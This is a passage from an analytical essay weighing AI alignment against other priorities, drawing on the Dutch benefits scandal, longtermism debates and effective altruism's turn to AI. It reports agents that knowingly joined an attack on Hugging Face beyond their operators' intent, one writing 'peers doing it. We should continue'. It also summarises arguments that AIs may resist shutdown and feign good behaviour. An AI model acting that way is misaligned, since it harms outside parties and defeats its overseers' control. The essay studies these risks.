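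The rules applied afterwards caused most of the harm. If a parent had forgotten a signature or paid their own share of the childcare fees late, the Dutch tax authority could demand back everything it had paid. Poorer families owed more because they had received more. If officials labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was over €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. It also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to seize money whether or not anyone had cheated. Some families lost their homes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The data protection authority called the handling of data on dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to *Dutch DPA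 fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this was mainly a failure of social alignment. The authority wanted to find applications likely to contain errors, and the program served that aim. There may also have been a direct failure, because if officials had judged foreigners more harshly in the past, the program would have learned their prejudice along with the real errors. But prejudice didn't come only from the data. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the authority investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, whom it identified with a database search rather than the risk scores.

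The developers could have removed citizenship as a factor, checked for proxies such as postcode, tested whether the program wrongly flagged foreigners more often than citizens, and shown officials the reasons for each score. This would have spared some families an investigation, but it wouldn't have changed the repayment rules or the pressure to recover money, or made officials tell parents what they had done wrong. Under those repayment rules, a program better at spotting missing signatures would have ruined more families.

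Some developers now attempt a more ambitious kind of alignment by training general-purpose models on written ethical principles. Such a model might have objected to bankrupting a family over a signature if it had been asked to process these cases. But someone at an AI company would then be deciding which government policies its software refuses to carry out, which is hardly less political.

Aligning the program with public opinion might not have protected the families either. Amnesty traces the harsh rules to decades of public and political anger about benefit fraud. Making the program follow the law would also not have been enough, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until 2019. A lawful program should not have used citizenship as a risk factor, but it could still have helped to collect the debts.

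Amnesty itself calls the program a "small but important" part of the scandal. The case is good evidence that serving an operator's aims isn't enough, but it doesn't show that software was the main problem. Officials seem to have mishandled the compensation too, this time in the parents' favour. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated had not been victims, and that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings. The finance ministry says it can't tell how many were wrongly compensated without reassessing every file. The courts are still dealing with the real victims, and in November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put the ruling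 to the government in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Why a democracy would still need technical control

Defenders of alignment research can accept all of this and reply that if nobody can control a system, a democracy can't control it either.

Korinek and Balwit imagine a society that agrees about everything and that builds, runs and fully controls its own AI. The operator's interests could not conflict with those of the rest of society, because the whole society is the operator. This society would still have to work out what it wants, convey that to the system and get the system to act on it. Any of these three steps of direct alignment can go wrong.

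The Hugging Face incident is a case in which better institutions alone would not have been enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The agents recognised that an attack on an outside company went beyond what their operators intended, and took part anyway. One of them wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". If OpenAI had been a public body with an elected board, the board would not have wanted the attack, but OpenAI did not want it either. The agents disregarded an intention that the operator and the public shared, so changing the operator would not have fixed the fault.

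A regulator could also have required the safeguards that Mitchell says were missing, or banned the test. Either step would have limited the damage without making the agents more obedient, and someone would still have had to design safeguards that worked.

The argument that alignment is necessary holds only if somebody builds the AI agents in question, a condition its supporters tend to leave out. A country that decided to do without such agents, and could persuade its rivals to do the same, would have no need to align them. So the argument can't be used against critics who would rather not build them at all.

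A few executives and officials decide which AI systems to train and when to release them, and some critics conclude that AI is not out of control. But it doesn't follow that those people control what the systems do afterwards. OpenAI's managers, for example, did not choose the attack on Hugging Face, although they chose to run the test that led to it.

Großmann's position is milder than the paper's title suggests. Großmann accepts that technical alignment is an important way to reduce risk, but argues that it can never provide a general guarantee and should complement political measures rather than replace them. Part of the case rests on proofs that no procedure can determine, for every sufficiently complex system, whether it will cause harm. As Großmann partly concedes, these results are weaker than they sound, because they don't rule out proofs about particular systems. Engineers often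 prove that a particular computer program will eventually stop, even though no procedure can determine this for every program.

Großmann's practical points are more worrying. A system that fails badly once in a million uses will fail badly a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. Agents that behave well on their own may also behave worse together. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow ethical principles. Organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did but followed the principles less well.

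Better control also does harm when the wrong people have it. Großmann cites the researchers Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, who argue that alignment methods can help with censorship and manipulation. A government that can't get a chatbot to stick to the party line would benefit from progress in direct alignment. Critics would do well to rely more on this argument than on the charge of solutionism, because it holds even if the technical work succeeds completely.

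### What the critics would do instead

Pi wants a public discussion of whether AGI is worth pursuing at all, with the power to limit research as well as products. Müller and Spielkamp propose assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights and studying how current models behave in particular places. AlgorithmWatch did such a study of elections in Germany and Switzerland and found that the models' safeguards often failed to recognise and protect regional candidates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends governing AI as a global commons. Korinek and Balwit, who do not oppose alignment research, suggest impact assessments, taxes on harmful uses and bans on the worst ones.

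Amnesty makes the most specific recommendations, including a ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people for fraud, a public register of government algorithms, and a compulsory human rights assessment at every stage from design to use. An assessment would probably have caught the citizenship factor in the Dutch program, but it might have done little about the repayment rules. Political remedies can also fail if nobody with power listens. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, and those in charge took years to acknowledge the scale of the problem.

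Some of the most worried alignment researchers also want limits, so the charge that they treat AGI as inevitable doesn't fit them. In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, called for AI development to stop "altogether" until researchers have solved alignment. Engineers can't bring that about, because it would take laws, treaties and inspectors, much like the limits on nuclear weapons that Pi admires.

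The institute and its critics would disagree later. Großmann objects that the institute still treats alignment as a problem researchers can solve once and for all, after which development can safely resume. Großmann fears that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures people need now. Pi's question would remain even if researchers found a solution, because the public might not want superintelligence even if it were safe. If the public did want superintelligence, the government would need people who knew how to control it.

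## The case for putting alignment first

A government could need people who know how to control advanced AI and still need nurses more. To rank alignment above other problems, its defenders make further claims about timing, danger and neglect. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025) sets out most of these claims. It was published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers and has called AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Combined with other defenders' claims about timing, its case has five premises.

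1. AI that outperforms people at most mental work may arrive soon.
2. It may not do what people intend.
3. If it took control, people could probably never take control back.
4. Few people are working to prevent this.
5. Work done before such AI exists counts for much more than work done afterwards.

80,000 Hours thinks AI this powerful could arrive before 2030, and it expects trouble even without malice. An AI told to raise a company's profits over the next ten years would fail if someone switched it off or changed its goal, and it could do more with extra money and computers. Almost any long-term goal would give a system the same reasons to protect itself and gain power. This might not matter if developers could choose a system's goals exactly, but they can't yet do so reliably. A capable system with the wrong goals would also have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

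80,000 Hours calls the loss of control a "one-way transition". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) contrasts such a loss with catastrophes like the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe but left survivors who could rebuild. People usually learn from a disaster and prepare better for the next, but they couldn't do so after an existential catastrophe, so prevention has to work the first time.

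AI safety is still a small field, but the argument that it is neglected weakens as it grows. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. By 2025 it put the number at a few thousand, roughly ten times as many, though no more than the staff of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

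Even if these five premises are all true, they show only that a problem is serious, and the same goes for the critics' premises about present harms. Showing that a problem should come first requires comparing work on it with other uses of the same people and money. Some defenders count only people alive now in that comparison, and others count everyone who might ever live.

### Counting only people alive now

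Many safety researchers say that longtermism isn't why they do the work. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander objected to introducing AI risk by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. The forecasts Alexander cited implied that AI might kill any reader under about 50, along with everyone they know. That claim requires no unusual philosophy, and it lets sceptics focus on whether the danger is real. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, written under the pseudonym AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, complained that talk of longtermism hides a pressing problem for people alive today.

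Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped direct large grants to AI safety, takes a similar view in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He has "very mixed feelings" about whether giving a good life to someone who would otherwise never exist is as good as preventing a death, but he still thinks AI deserves the attention, mostly because the risk is so big and neglected.

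In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use in areas such as road safety. They estimate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing these catastrophes even if future generations don't matter.

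That conclusion covers three dangers, however, and doesn't put AI first among them. A programme can also pass a government's cost-benefit test and still save fewer lives per dollar than mosquito nets. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, roughly estimated the cost of saving a living person by various means. AI safety was cheaper per life saved than mosquito nets, but the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Lifland concluded that a strong preference for work on existential risk may depend on caring about future people. Counting only the living therefore gives good support for doing much more about AI, but weaker support for putting it first.

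It can even support building superintelligence sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. This is striking because Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI. In the simplest version of his model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch increases average remaining life when

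(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended the average from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would put the limit at 33 percent.

Bostrom then adds the option of delaying the launch while researchers make the AI safer. The best delay is usually a few years at most, because people keep dying in the meantime. So the model still gives researchers a reason to work on alignment, but it counts against a long or permanent ban. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who fears dying in an AI catastrophe himself, calls the case for speeding up abhorrent. The model also treats extinction as no worse than eight billion separate deaths. Bostrom adopts this view to see what follows from it and leaves future generations for later work. But anyone who wants a long pause and says that only people alive today count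 has to explain why Bostrom's calculation is wrong, perhaps by disputing the 1,400 years.

### Counting future generations

The argument in Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) requires that the future could hold a vast number of people, that losing those lives would be a great loss, and that we can change the odds of losing them. Their smallest scenario has ten billion people per century for a million years, or a hundred trillion lives. The scenarios with space settlement are so much larger that they dominate the probability-weighted average. Even a one-in-10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to that average. If so many lives are at stake, preventing extinction can matter more than almost anything else, even if the danger is small.

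This version requires a further premise that its supporters often leave unstated. Thorstad shows in *High Risk, Low Reward* that a high risk of extinction can make preventing it less valuable than it looks. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in every century, for ever. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries in total, including this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, then gains 2 percent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk were 2 percent per century, humanity could expect 50 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain 0.2 percent of 50, also a tenth of a century. In both cases the gain is worth having but far from astronomical.

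To argue that reducing a high risk has astronomical value, longtermists have to assume that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's point that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very low or very high chance of surviving a billion years. A constant risk of 20 percent per century would make that chance almost zero, so anyone who accepts Beckstead's point has to give some weight to the possibility that the risk will fall. Some longtermists expect aligned AI to lower it.

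Alexander gives an example in which the two ways of counting lead to different choices. Someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1 percent chance of killing all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, a person who counts only the living would value the two options equally, at 100 million lives each. A longtermist, who also counts future people, would prevent the war. Alexander doubts that such choices often come up in practice.

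The philosopher William MacAskill replied to Alexander that the agreement is fragile, because if AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would gradually leave, while longtermists would look for the next-best way to protect the future. MacAskill also worried that people who care only about the present might hear how much a superintelligence could do for them and decide to build it faster. Four years later, Bostrom's model gave them a formal argument for building it faster.

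Longtermism also draws objections that don't apply to the ordinary version of the argument. Crary (2023), a philosopher, calls longtermists "shockingly dismissive" of disasters that would kill huge numbers of people but let humanity recover. Someone who counts only the living would consider a billion deaths equally bad whether or not humanity recovered. Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, warn that the longtermist argument goes too far, since it implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk.

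### "Big bang, low bar"

Both versions are easier to defend if even a small chance of disaster demands attention. The philosopher Huw Price defends that principle in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Institutions already assign the burden of proof according to which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction carry the heavier burden of proof.

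Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died in the launch the next day. NASA's management claimed to aim for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers thought the real figure was nearer one in 100. Price suggests that the limit on risk for a technology that might endanger everyone should be at least as strict as the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in ten million.

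One objection is that anyone could then stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises you a fantastic reward for your wallet, and you hand it over because the promise might just be true. Price answers that we have to rely on experts to sort serious warnings from silly ones, and that leading AI scientists think the risk is much more than tiny.

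This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the risk without examining it. It is less effective against the editorial's other complaint, that talk of doomsday helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation, because that could be true even if the danger is real. Price's principle also doesn't rank the dangers that deserve attention, and nuclear war and engineered pandemics meet its low threshold too. The Challenger engineers wanted to postpone the launch, so their story supports delaying dangerous AI at least as well as it supports research on aligning it. Price wants one research community to work on both short-term and long-term risks.

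### Which problem can wait

The argument about timing gives stronger support for putting alignment first. Suppose a town has one repair crew. The school roof has a leak that costs $10,000 a week. The flood wall has a crack, and there is a one-in-five chance that the river will break through in ten weeks and destroy the town. The roof takes six weeks to repair and the wall takes eight. If the crew starts with the roof, it can't finish the wall in time. If it starts with the wall, the roof leaks for eight weeks longer, which costs another $80,000. The crew should start with the wall, even though only the roof has done any damage so far. If the flood were three years away, the crew could safely start with the roof.

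Defenders of alignment think that preparing for superintelligence, like preparing for a flood, has to begin before it arrives. AlgorithmWatch, which criticises this view, quotes the longtermists MacAskill and Moorhouse as saying that "some solutions need to be started well in advance". The argument is that research on a new kind of system takes years and that alignment research would be useless once an AI had taken permanent control, whereas work on poverty would still be useful in ten years.

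Postponing work on many present harms does permanent damage. Donors can return to funding mosquito nets later, but that won't bring back the children who die of malaria in the meantime. The argument for putting alignment first also applies mainly to money and people that could go to either problem, because a nurse who puts off treating patients doesn't speed up alignment research.

Early research could also prove useless if future AI works very differently from today's systems. 80,000 Hours answers that if powerful AI comes soon, it will probably share some features with them, and that an experienced research community would help even if many of its current methods became obsolete. That is plausible and suggests that early work has some value, but it doesn't show that this work is worth more than saving lives now.

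Every cause can claim to be urgent, and some have good grounds. Species that climate change drives extinct are lost for good, and a government that builds a surveillance system may never give it up. In *Against longtermism*, Masrani complains that longtermists could justify taking money from any charity by manipulating the numbers. Counting only people alive today removes one of those numbers, the size of the future population, but leaves the probability of disaster open to manipulation.

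A fairer test is whether delaying work on a problem for another year would cause a permanent loss that work this year would prevent. Alignment research passes this test if superintelligence is near and early research helps. Unlike the town with its flood, though, society might be able to postpone superintelligence. Companies decide how fast to build, and governments could slow them down. A long slowdown would make alignment research less urgent, so the argument is strongest for people who think nobody will manage to slow the companies down.

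### Whether better institutions would be enough

Some critics think people could avoid the danger from AI by fixing human failings instead. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this as the "argument from human frailty" in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. On this view, AI can threaten humanity only if people are reckless, greedy, ignorant or badly organised. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger, and there are many other reasons to do it. So society has little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

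The Hugging Face incident lends this some support, since the missing safeguards might have prevented the attack without any advance in alignment.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, accept that reducing human failings would prevent many serious harms but reject the conclusion that alignment is overprioritised. They argue that finding out which failings matter most requires studying how an AI takeover might happen. They also doubt that every danger involves a failing. Separate groups of researchers might each act reasonably, yet others could combine their results into something dangerous. A defender could call the lack of coordination a failing too, but then every technological disaster would count as human frailty and the claim would be uninformative.

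Ignorance is also on the list of failings, and the remedy is often technical research. If a bridge collapses because nobody understood metal fatigue, engineers have to study it. Alignment research might be the equivalent for AI, so the critics can't assume that curing human failings would make it unnecessary.

Swoboda and colleagues add that people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough, and that with superintelligence they would probably get only one chance. Experts as prominent as Hinton and Yann LeCun, another founder of modern machine learning, disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. These are good reasons not to rely on institutions alone, but they apply equally to relying on alignment alone, because fallible researchers would have to do the work and hurried companies would have to apply it.

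The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that people could intervene before a superintelligence exists, but they doubt that anyone could rely on switching it off afterwards, because it might deceive or persuade the people in charge. 80,000 Hours itself recommends liability laws, protection for whistleblowers and controls on computing power alongside technical research. It would therefore be more accurate to say that preventing a loss of control comes first, and that alignment research is one way of doing that. Someone who thinks governments can stop companies from building superintelligence could accept that priority and still put any additional money into legal work rather than alignment research.

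## How effective altruists disagree among themselves about priorities

Effective altruists disagree about how much of their money and time should go to AI. Some think their movement now overprioritises it, and a few of their reasons resemble those of outside critics.

### From mosquito nets to AI

Effective altruism started with charity for the world's poorest people. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces it to two small Oxford non-profits. Giving What We Can began in 2009 to help people find effective charities and pledge part of their income to them, and 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. When effective altruists first surveyed themselves in 2015, global health and poverty was clearly their top cause.

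By 2019, 42 percent of members had switched causes since joining, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*. Of those who switched, 57 percent had moved away from global poverty, and 54 percent towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Julie Pedersen and David Moss analysed about 1,850 responses and found that AI and global health tied for first place. AI was a top priority for 35 percent of respondents and global health for 30 percent. On average, respondents would give about 37 percent of the movement's resources to helping people in the near term, 35 percent to longtermist causes (a category that included global catastrophic risks) and 24 percent to helping animals.

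The most involved members lean further towards AI. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9 percent to longtermist causes and 29.6 percent to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7 and 45.8 percent. Involvement may persuade people that AI matters more, or people who doubt this may leave. The survey data don't show which explanation is right, so the views of committed members are weaker evidence for AI's importance than they appear.

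Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* describes a kind of deception, in which the movement marketed itself as charity for the poor and then turned its recruits towards AI. Some members partly agree, saying that the people running its community programmes have long measured success mainly by how many participants moved into AI careers. If so, newcomers who joined to fight malaria deserved to know. But some of them were simply persuaded. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told the news agency AFP that he had at first found the focus on AI "a little bit off-putting", but added, "I was totally wrong about it."

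Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that AI safety gets the most emphasis in the movement, but that global health has received much more money for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

### Whether longtermism caused the shift

Some effective altruists object to longtermism and want the movement to return to its original priorities. They accept that future lives count as much as present ones, but they argue that nobody can estimate the odds of extinction well or tell whether a grant has changed them, whereas a charity can count the bed nets it hands out. They would have small donors give to proven work on health, poverty and animals, and leave speculative projects to large foundations.

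Other members dispute this explanation. They say effective altruists turned to AI because many came to expect AGI within 10 or 20 years and thought it might kill people alive today. The survey figures partly support them. Pedersen and Moss found that ratings of AI rose between 2022 and 2024 while agreement with longtermism fell slightly. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a sample of effective altruists as seemingly lukewarm about longtermism.

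Even so, Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who put the very long-term future first tended to rate AI higher and global health lower. The most likely interpretation is that shorter forecasts caused most of the recent growth, while longtermism still helps explain which members put AI first.

The objection about measurement applies even to donors who care only about people alive today and expect AGI soon, because they still can't check whether a grant for alignment research made anyone safer.

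### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

For years 80,000 Hours ranked AI first but also researched careers in many other fields. In March 2025 it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that its new effort would go into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It argued that AGI could arrive soon, that the risks were neglected, and that there was still time to influence AI before laws and norms were in place.

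The organisation kept its old articles online and continued to list jobs unconnected with AI on its job board, though with a higher bar for including them. It would do "little to no investigation" into those careers. Work on pandemics still qualifies where AI makes them more likely, because the staff now ask how much each project would help AI go better.

80,000 Hours says its values have not changed. It still wants to do the most good for others, whatever the cause, and thinks the facts now favour focusing on AI. It admits that the fields it is leaving will become more neglected. It points people to other advisers, such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, and invites someone to start a careers service for nuclear security or biosecurity.

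This defence relies on specialisation. A movement can cover many causes even if each organisation in it covers one, but only if somebody covers the remaining causes. By the movement's own reasoning about neglectedness, when a large adviser stops working on nuclear weapons or animal welfare, the marginal value of advice on those causes should rise. The announcement therefore gives one organisation a good reason to concentrate on AI, but gives the next a weaker reason to do the same.

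Personal fit also limits how far anyone should follow the ranking. Suppose a typical person would do three times as much good in AI safety as in animal welfare. A campaigner who is five times as effective as the typical animal advocate, but only average at AI work, would still do more good in animal welfare. 80,000 Hours agrees that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI, though its critics sometimes overlook this.

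Some effective altruists objected more to how 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI than to the shift itself. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer said the change might be justified but was uneasy about the lack of transparency and input. Others worried that the organisation would lose credibility if AI progress stalled.

Forum user untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours promise in advance to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that its plan was going wrong, but that its threshold for changing course would be fairly high. AI's progress since then gives it no reason to return to a broader focus. But the proposed test would detect only a mistaken forecast, so 80,000 Hours would pass even if AGI arrived on schedule and its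 careers advice had done nothing to make AGI safer.

### Dividing money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, also considers AI a very important problem, but it practises "worldview diversification", which means dividing resources among several moral outlooks instead of funding only the top-ranked cause.

Karnofsky explained the method in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), when he was helping to run the organisation. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, values or how to handle uncertainty, and they are often hard to separate.

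His clearest example compares people with chickens. GiveWell estimated that about $100 spent on mosquito nets prevented the loss of one year of human life. Campaigns to get companies to stop caging hens spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25 percent better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, and $100 buys 10,000. The hen campaigns therefore did 100 times as much good as the nets if a human year is worth 100 hen-years, and none if hens don't matter morally. Few people's values would make the two charities equally good, so a funder that followed only its best guess would abandon one of them.

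Karnofsky's first argument against putting all the money into one worldview is diminishing returns. In fields such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, he guessed, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal portions of money to divide among ten worldviews. The first portion does 5 units of good if it goes to the best worldview and 1 unit if it goes to any of the others. Putting all ten portions into the best worldview does 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while giving one portion to each does 5 + 9 = 14.

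If Karnofsky's rule held at every scale, the funder would do the most good not with an even split but by giving the best worldview ten times as much as each of the others, or about 53 percent of the budget. That would do about 15.7 units of good.

The argument also depends on the worldviews being fairly close. If the best one were more than nine times as good as the others, putting everything into it would beat the even split. Karnofsky accepts that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. A longtermist who counts 10³² future lives sees a far larger gap than that, so won't find the argument persuasive.

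His second argument doesn't require a common scale. He imagines people with different values who must agree how to use their money before they know who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up far richer than the others will fund everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. Under Karnofsky's rule, a rich person who kept only a tenth of the money for their own cause would still achieve half as much for it as by keeping everything, and the others would gain a great deal.

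Coefficient Giving now relies most on a related moral argument, set out in *Worldview Diversification*. The organisation names four worldviews, which favour global health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific progress, and the inclusion of animals. It doubts that any neutral scale can compare them, so it divides money mainly by how credible it finds each one. It admits that it has no precise formula and will fail to maximise impact by any single standard.

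*The train to crazy town* contrasts worldview diversification with its main alternative, a more centralised method in which the funder multiplies what is at stake under each moral theory by the theory's credibility and adds up the results. With this method, a theory that the funder hardly believes can determine where all the money goes if the stakes under that theory are high enough. Worldview diversification prevents this by limiting how much money the funder allocates to any one theory.

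In practice, the method has maintained funding for global health while Coefficient Giving's work on AI grew. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* credits its global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives and says it has supported AI safety since 2015. The organisation promised GiveWell $175 million for 2026.

### Objections to dividing the money

Nuño Sempere makes the most damaging criticism in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), which shows that giving each cause a fixed annual budget can leave every cause worse off than it needs to be.

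Suppose the last million dollars in the health budget would save 100 lives this year and 300 next year, because better projects are coming. The last million in the AI budget would pay for six good research projects this year but only two next year. If the funder moves a million from health to AI this year and the same amount back next year, it saves 100 fewer lives this year and 300 more next year, and it funds six more research projects this year and two fewer next year. Overall, it saves 200 more lives and funds four more projects, without having to decide how many lives a research project is worth.

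Coefficient Giving's claim that worldviews have no common scale therefore doesn't answer this objection. Allowing trades between the two budgets would answer it, and Sempere accepts that more elaborate versions of the method can probably do so. The funder would still have to predict which years will be good, which is far harder for AI research than for mosquito nets. Sempere would prefer funders to estimate the relative value of different causes and even out their marginal value, but says such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative longtermist work.

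Another worry is that one organisation is making all these choices, because a funder can divide its money among four worldviews and still have the same blind spots in each. Jack Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, notes that in AI safety Coefficient Giving almost always gives at least ten times as much as any other funder. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where charities asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan.

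Lewars, who runs an advisory service for donors and declares the conflict of interest, wants a handful of large funders instead. Having more funders could make it easier for a harmful project to get money, because it needs only one enthusiastic backer. Lewars takes that danger seriously, especially in AI safety, but thinks a few funders who share their assessments would be safer than one with no equal to check it.

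### Whether the movement is losing its purpose

Some effective altruists accept the case for AI safety but fear that the movement has stopped asking what AI safety is for. Groups that used to debate how to do the most good now present themselves as AI organisations, and their members talk less about poverty, animals or giving away their income. These critics think 80,000 Hours' decision suggests that the search for the best cause is over.

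Some effective altruists worry that people will start to value the means more than the end. An organisation might take on safer, more respectable projects to gain influence, intending to use it later to prevent extinction, but never do so. One critic has met people who completed an introductory AI safety course and seemed not to have heard of existential risk. The course's summary reading began with discrimination, copyright and the exploitation of workers. The critic complains that AI safety gives these harms too much space, although outside critics say it ignores them.

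Arden Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, agreed that there were some concerning signs and wanted more research comparing causes. But she had met people in AI safety who questioned whether the prevailing plans were best for the world. She thought a central difficulty for effective altruism was staying open to new evidence while pursuing one goal with enough focus. Any organisation that acts on a ranking faces this difficulty, since it would get little done if it reopened the question every month.

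Some people thought effective altruism would fade away as AI safety grew, and others wanted it to return to its classic causes. In 2025 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, proposed a "third way" between these views in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He recommended that the movement work on making the whole transition to a society with AGI go well, including neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems, their character, their power to persuade people, and the concentration of power among a few people.

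MacAskill's plan would bring the movement closer to critics who worry about who controls AI. It would do less to satisfy members who think AI already gets too much attention, because nearly all the new causes are about AI too.

Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, objects that headlines misrepresent the movement. Olvera credits it with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell, helping to ban the pesticides most often used in suicides, getting lead out of paint, and funding campaigns to build more housing. Olvera says AI safety is becoming a separate movement with its own training programmes, and many people join it because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism. Olvera also says that those who put the chance of extinction above 50 percent are a loud minority, and that most AI safety work is on narrower problems such as cybersecurity and export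 controls.

The list is good evidence against the claim that effective altruism is only about AI. It is weaker evidence about current priorities, because it covers achievements from many years and doesn't show where new money and recruits will go. Olvera's account of AI safety is also based largely on personal acquaintance. But if the two movements are separating, a criticism of AI safety's priorities no longer automatically applies to effective altruism's.

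### Ties to the AI companies

A separation would also weaken the accusation in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). Williams thinks effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to restrain them and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and would prefer humanists to lead instead.

eNCA reports that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was by many accounts a key figure in the early days of effective altruism, though he now distances himself from it. Financial ties may soon matter more than these personal ones. Lewars discusses a potential windfall of more than $37 billion for charity from people who have grown rich from AI. Charities that hand out mosquito nets could then benefit when AI companies' share prices rise, and a ban on superintelligence would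 probably lower those prices.

This is a serious conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone has acted on it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes nearly the opposite accusation, that groups tied to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Both accusations could be partly true if these groups supported only rules that Anthropic could accept. A good test would be whether groups expecting money from Anthropic's staff support measures that would cost the company a lot.

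Williams's charge about handing over the future concerns values more than money. Someone might welcome a future run by AI systems if they thought those systems could live good lives. Effective altruists in general don't seem committed to that view. In the 2024 survey, they were on average mildly sceptical that most of the future's value will come from the experiences of digital minds.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

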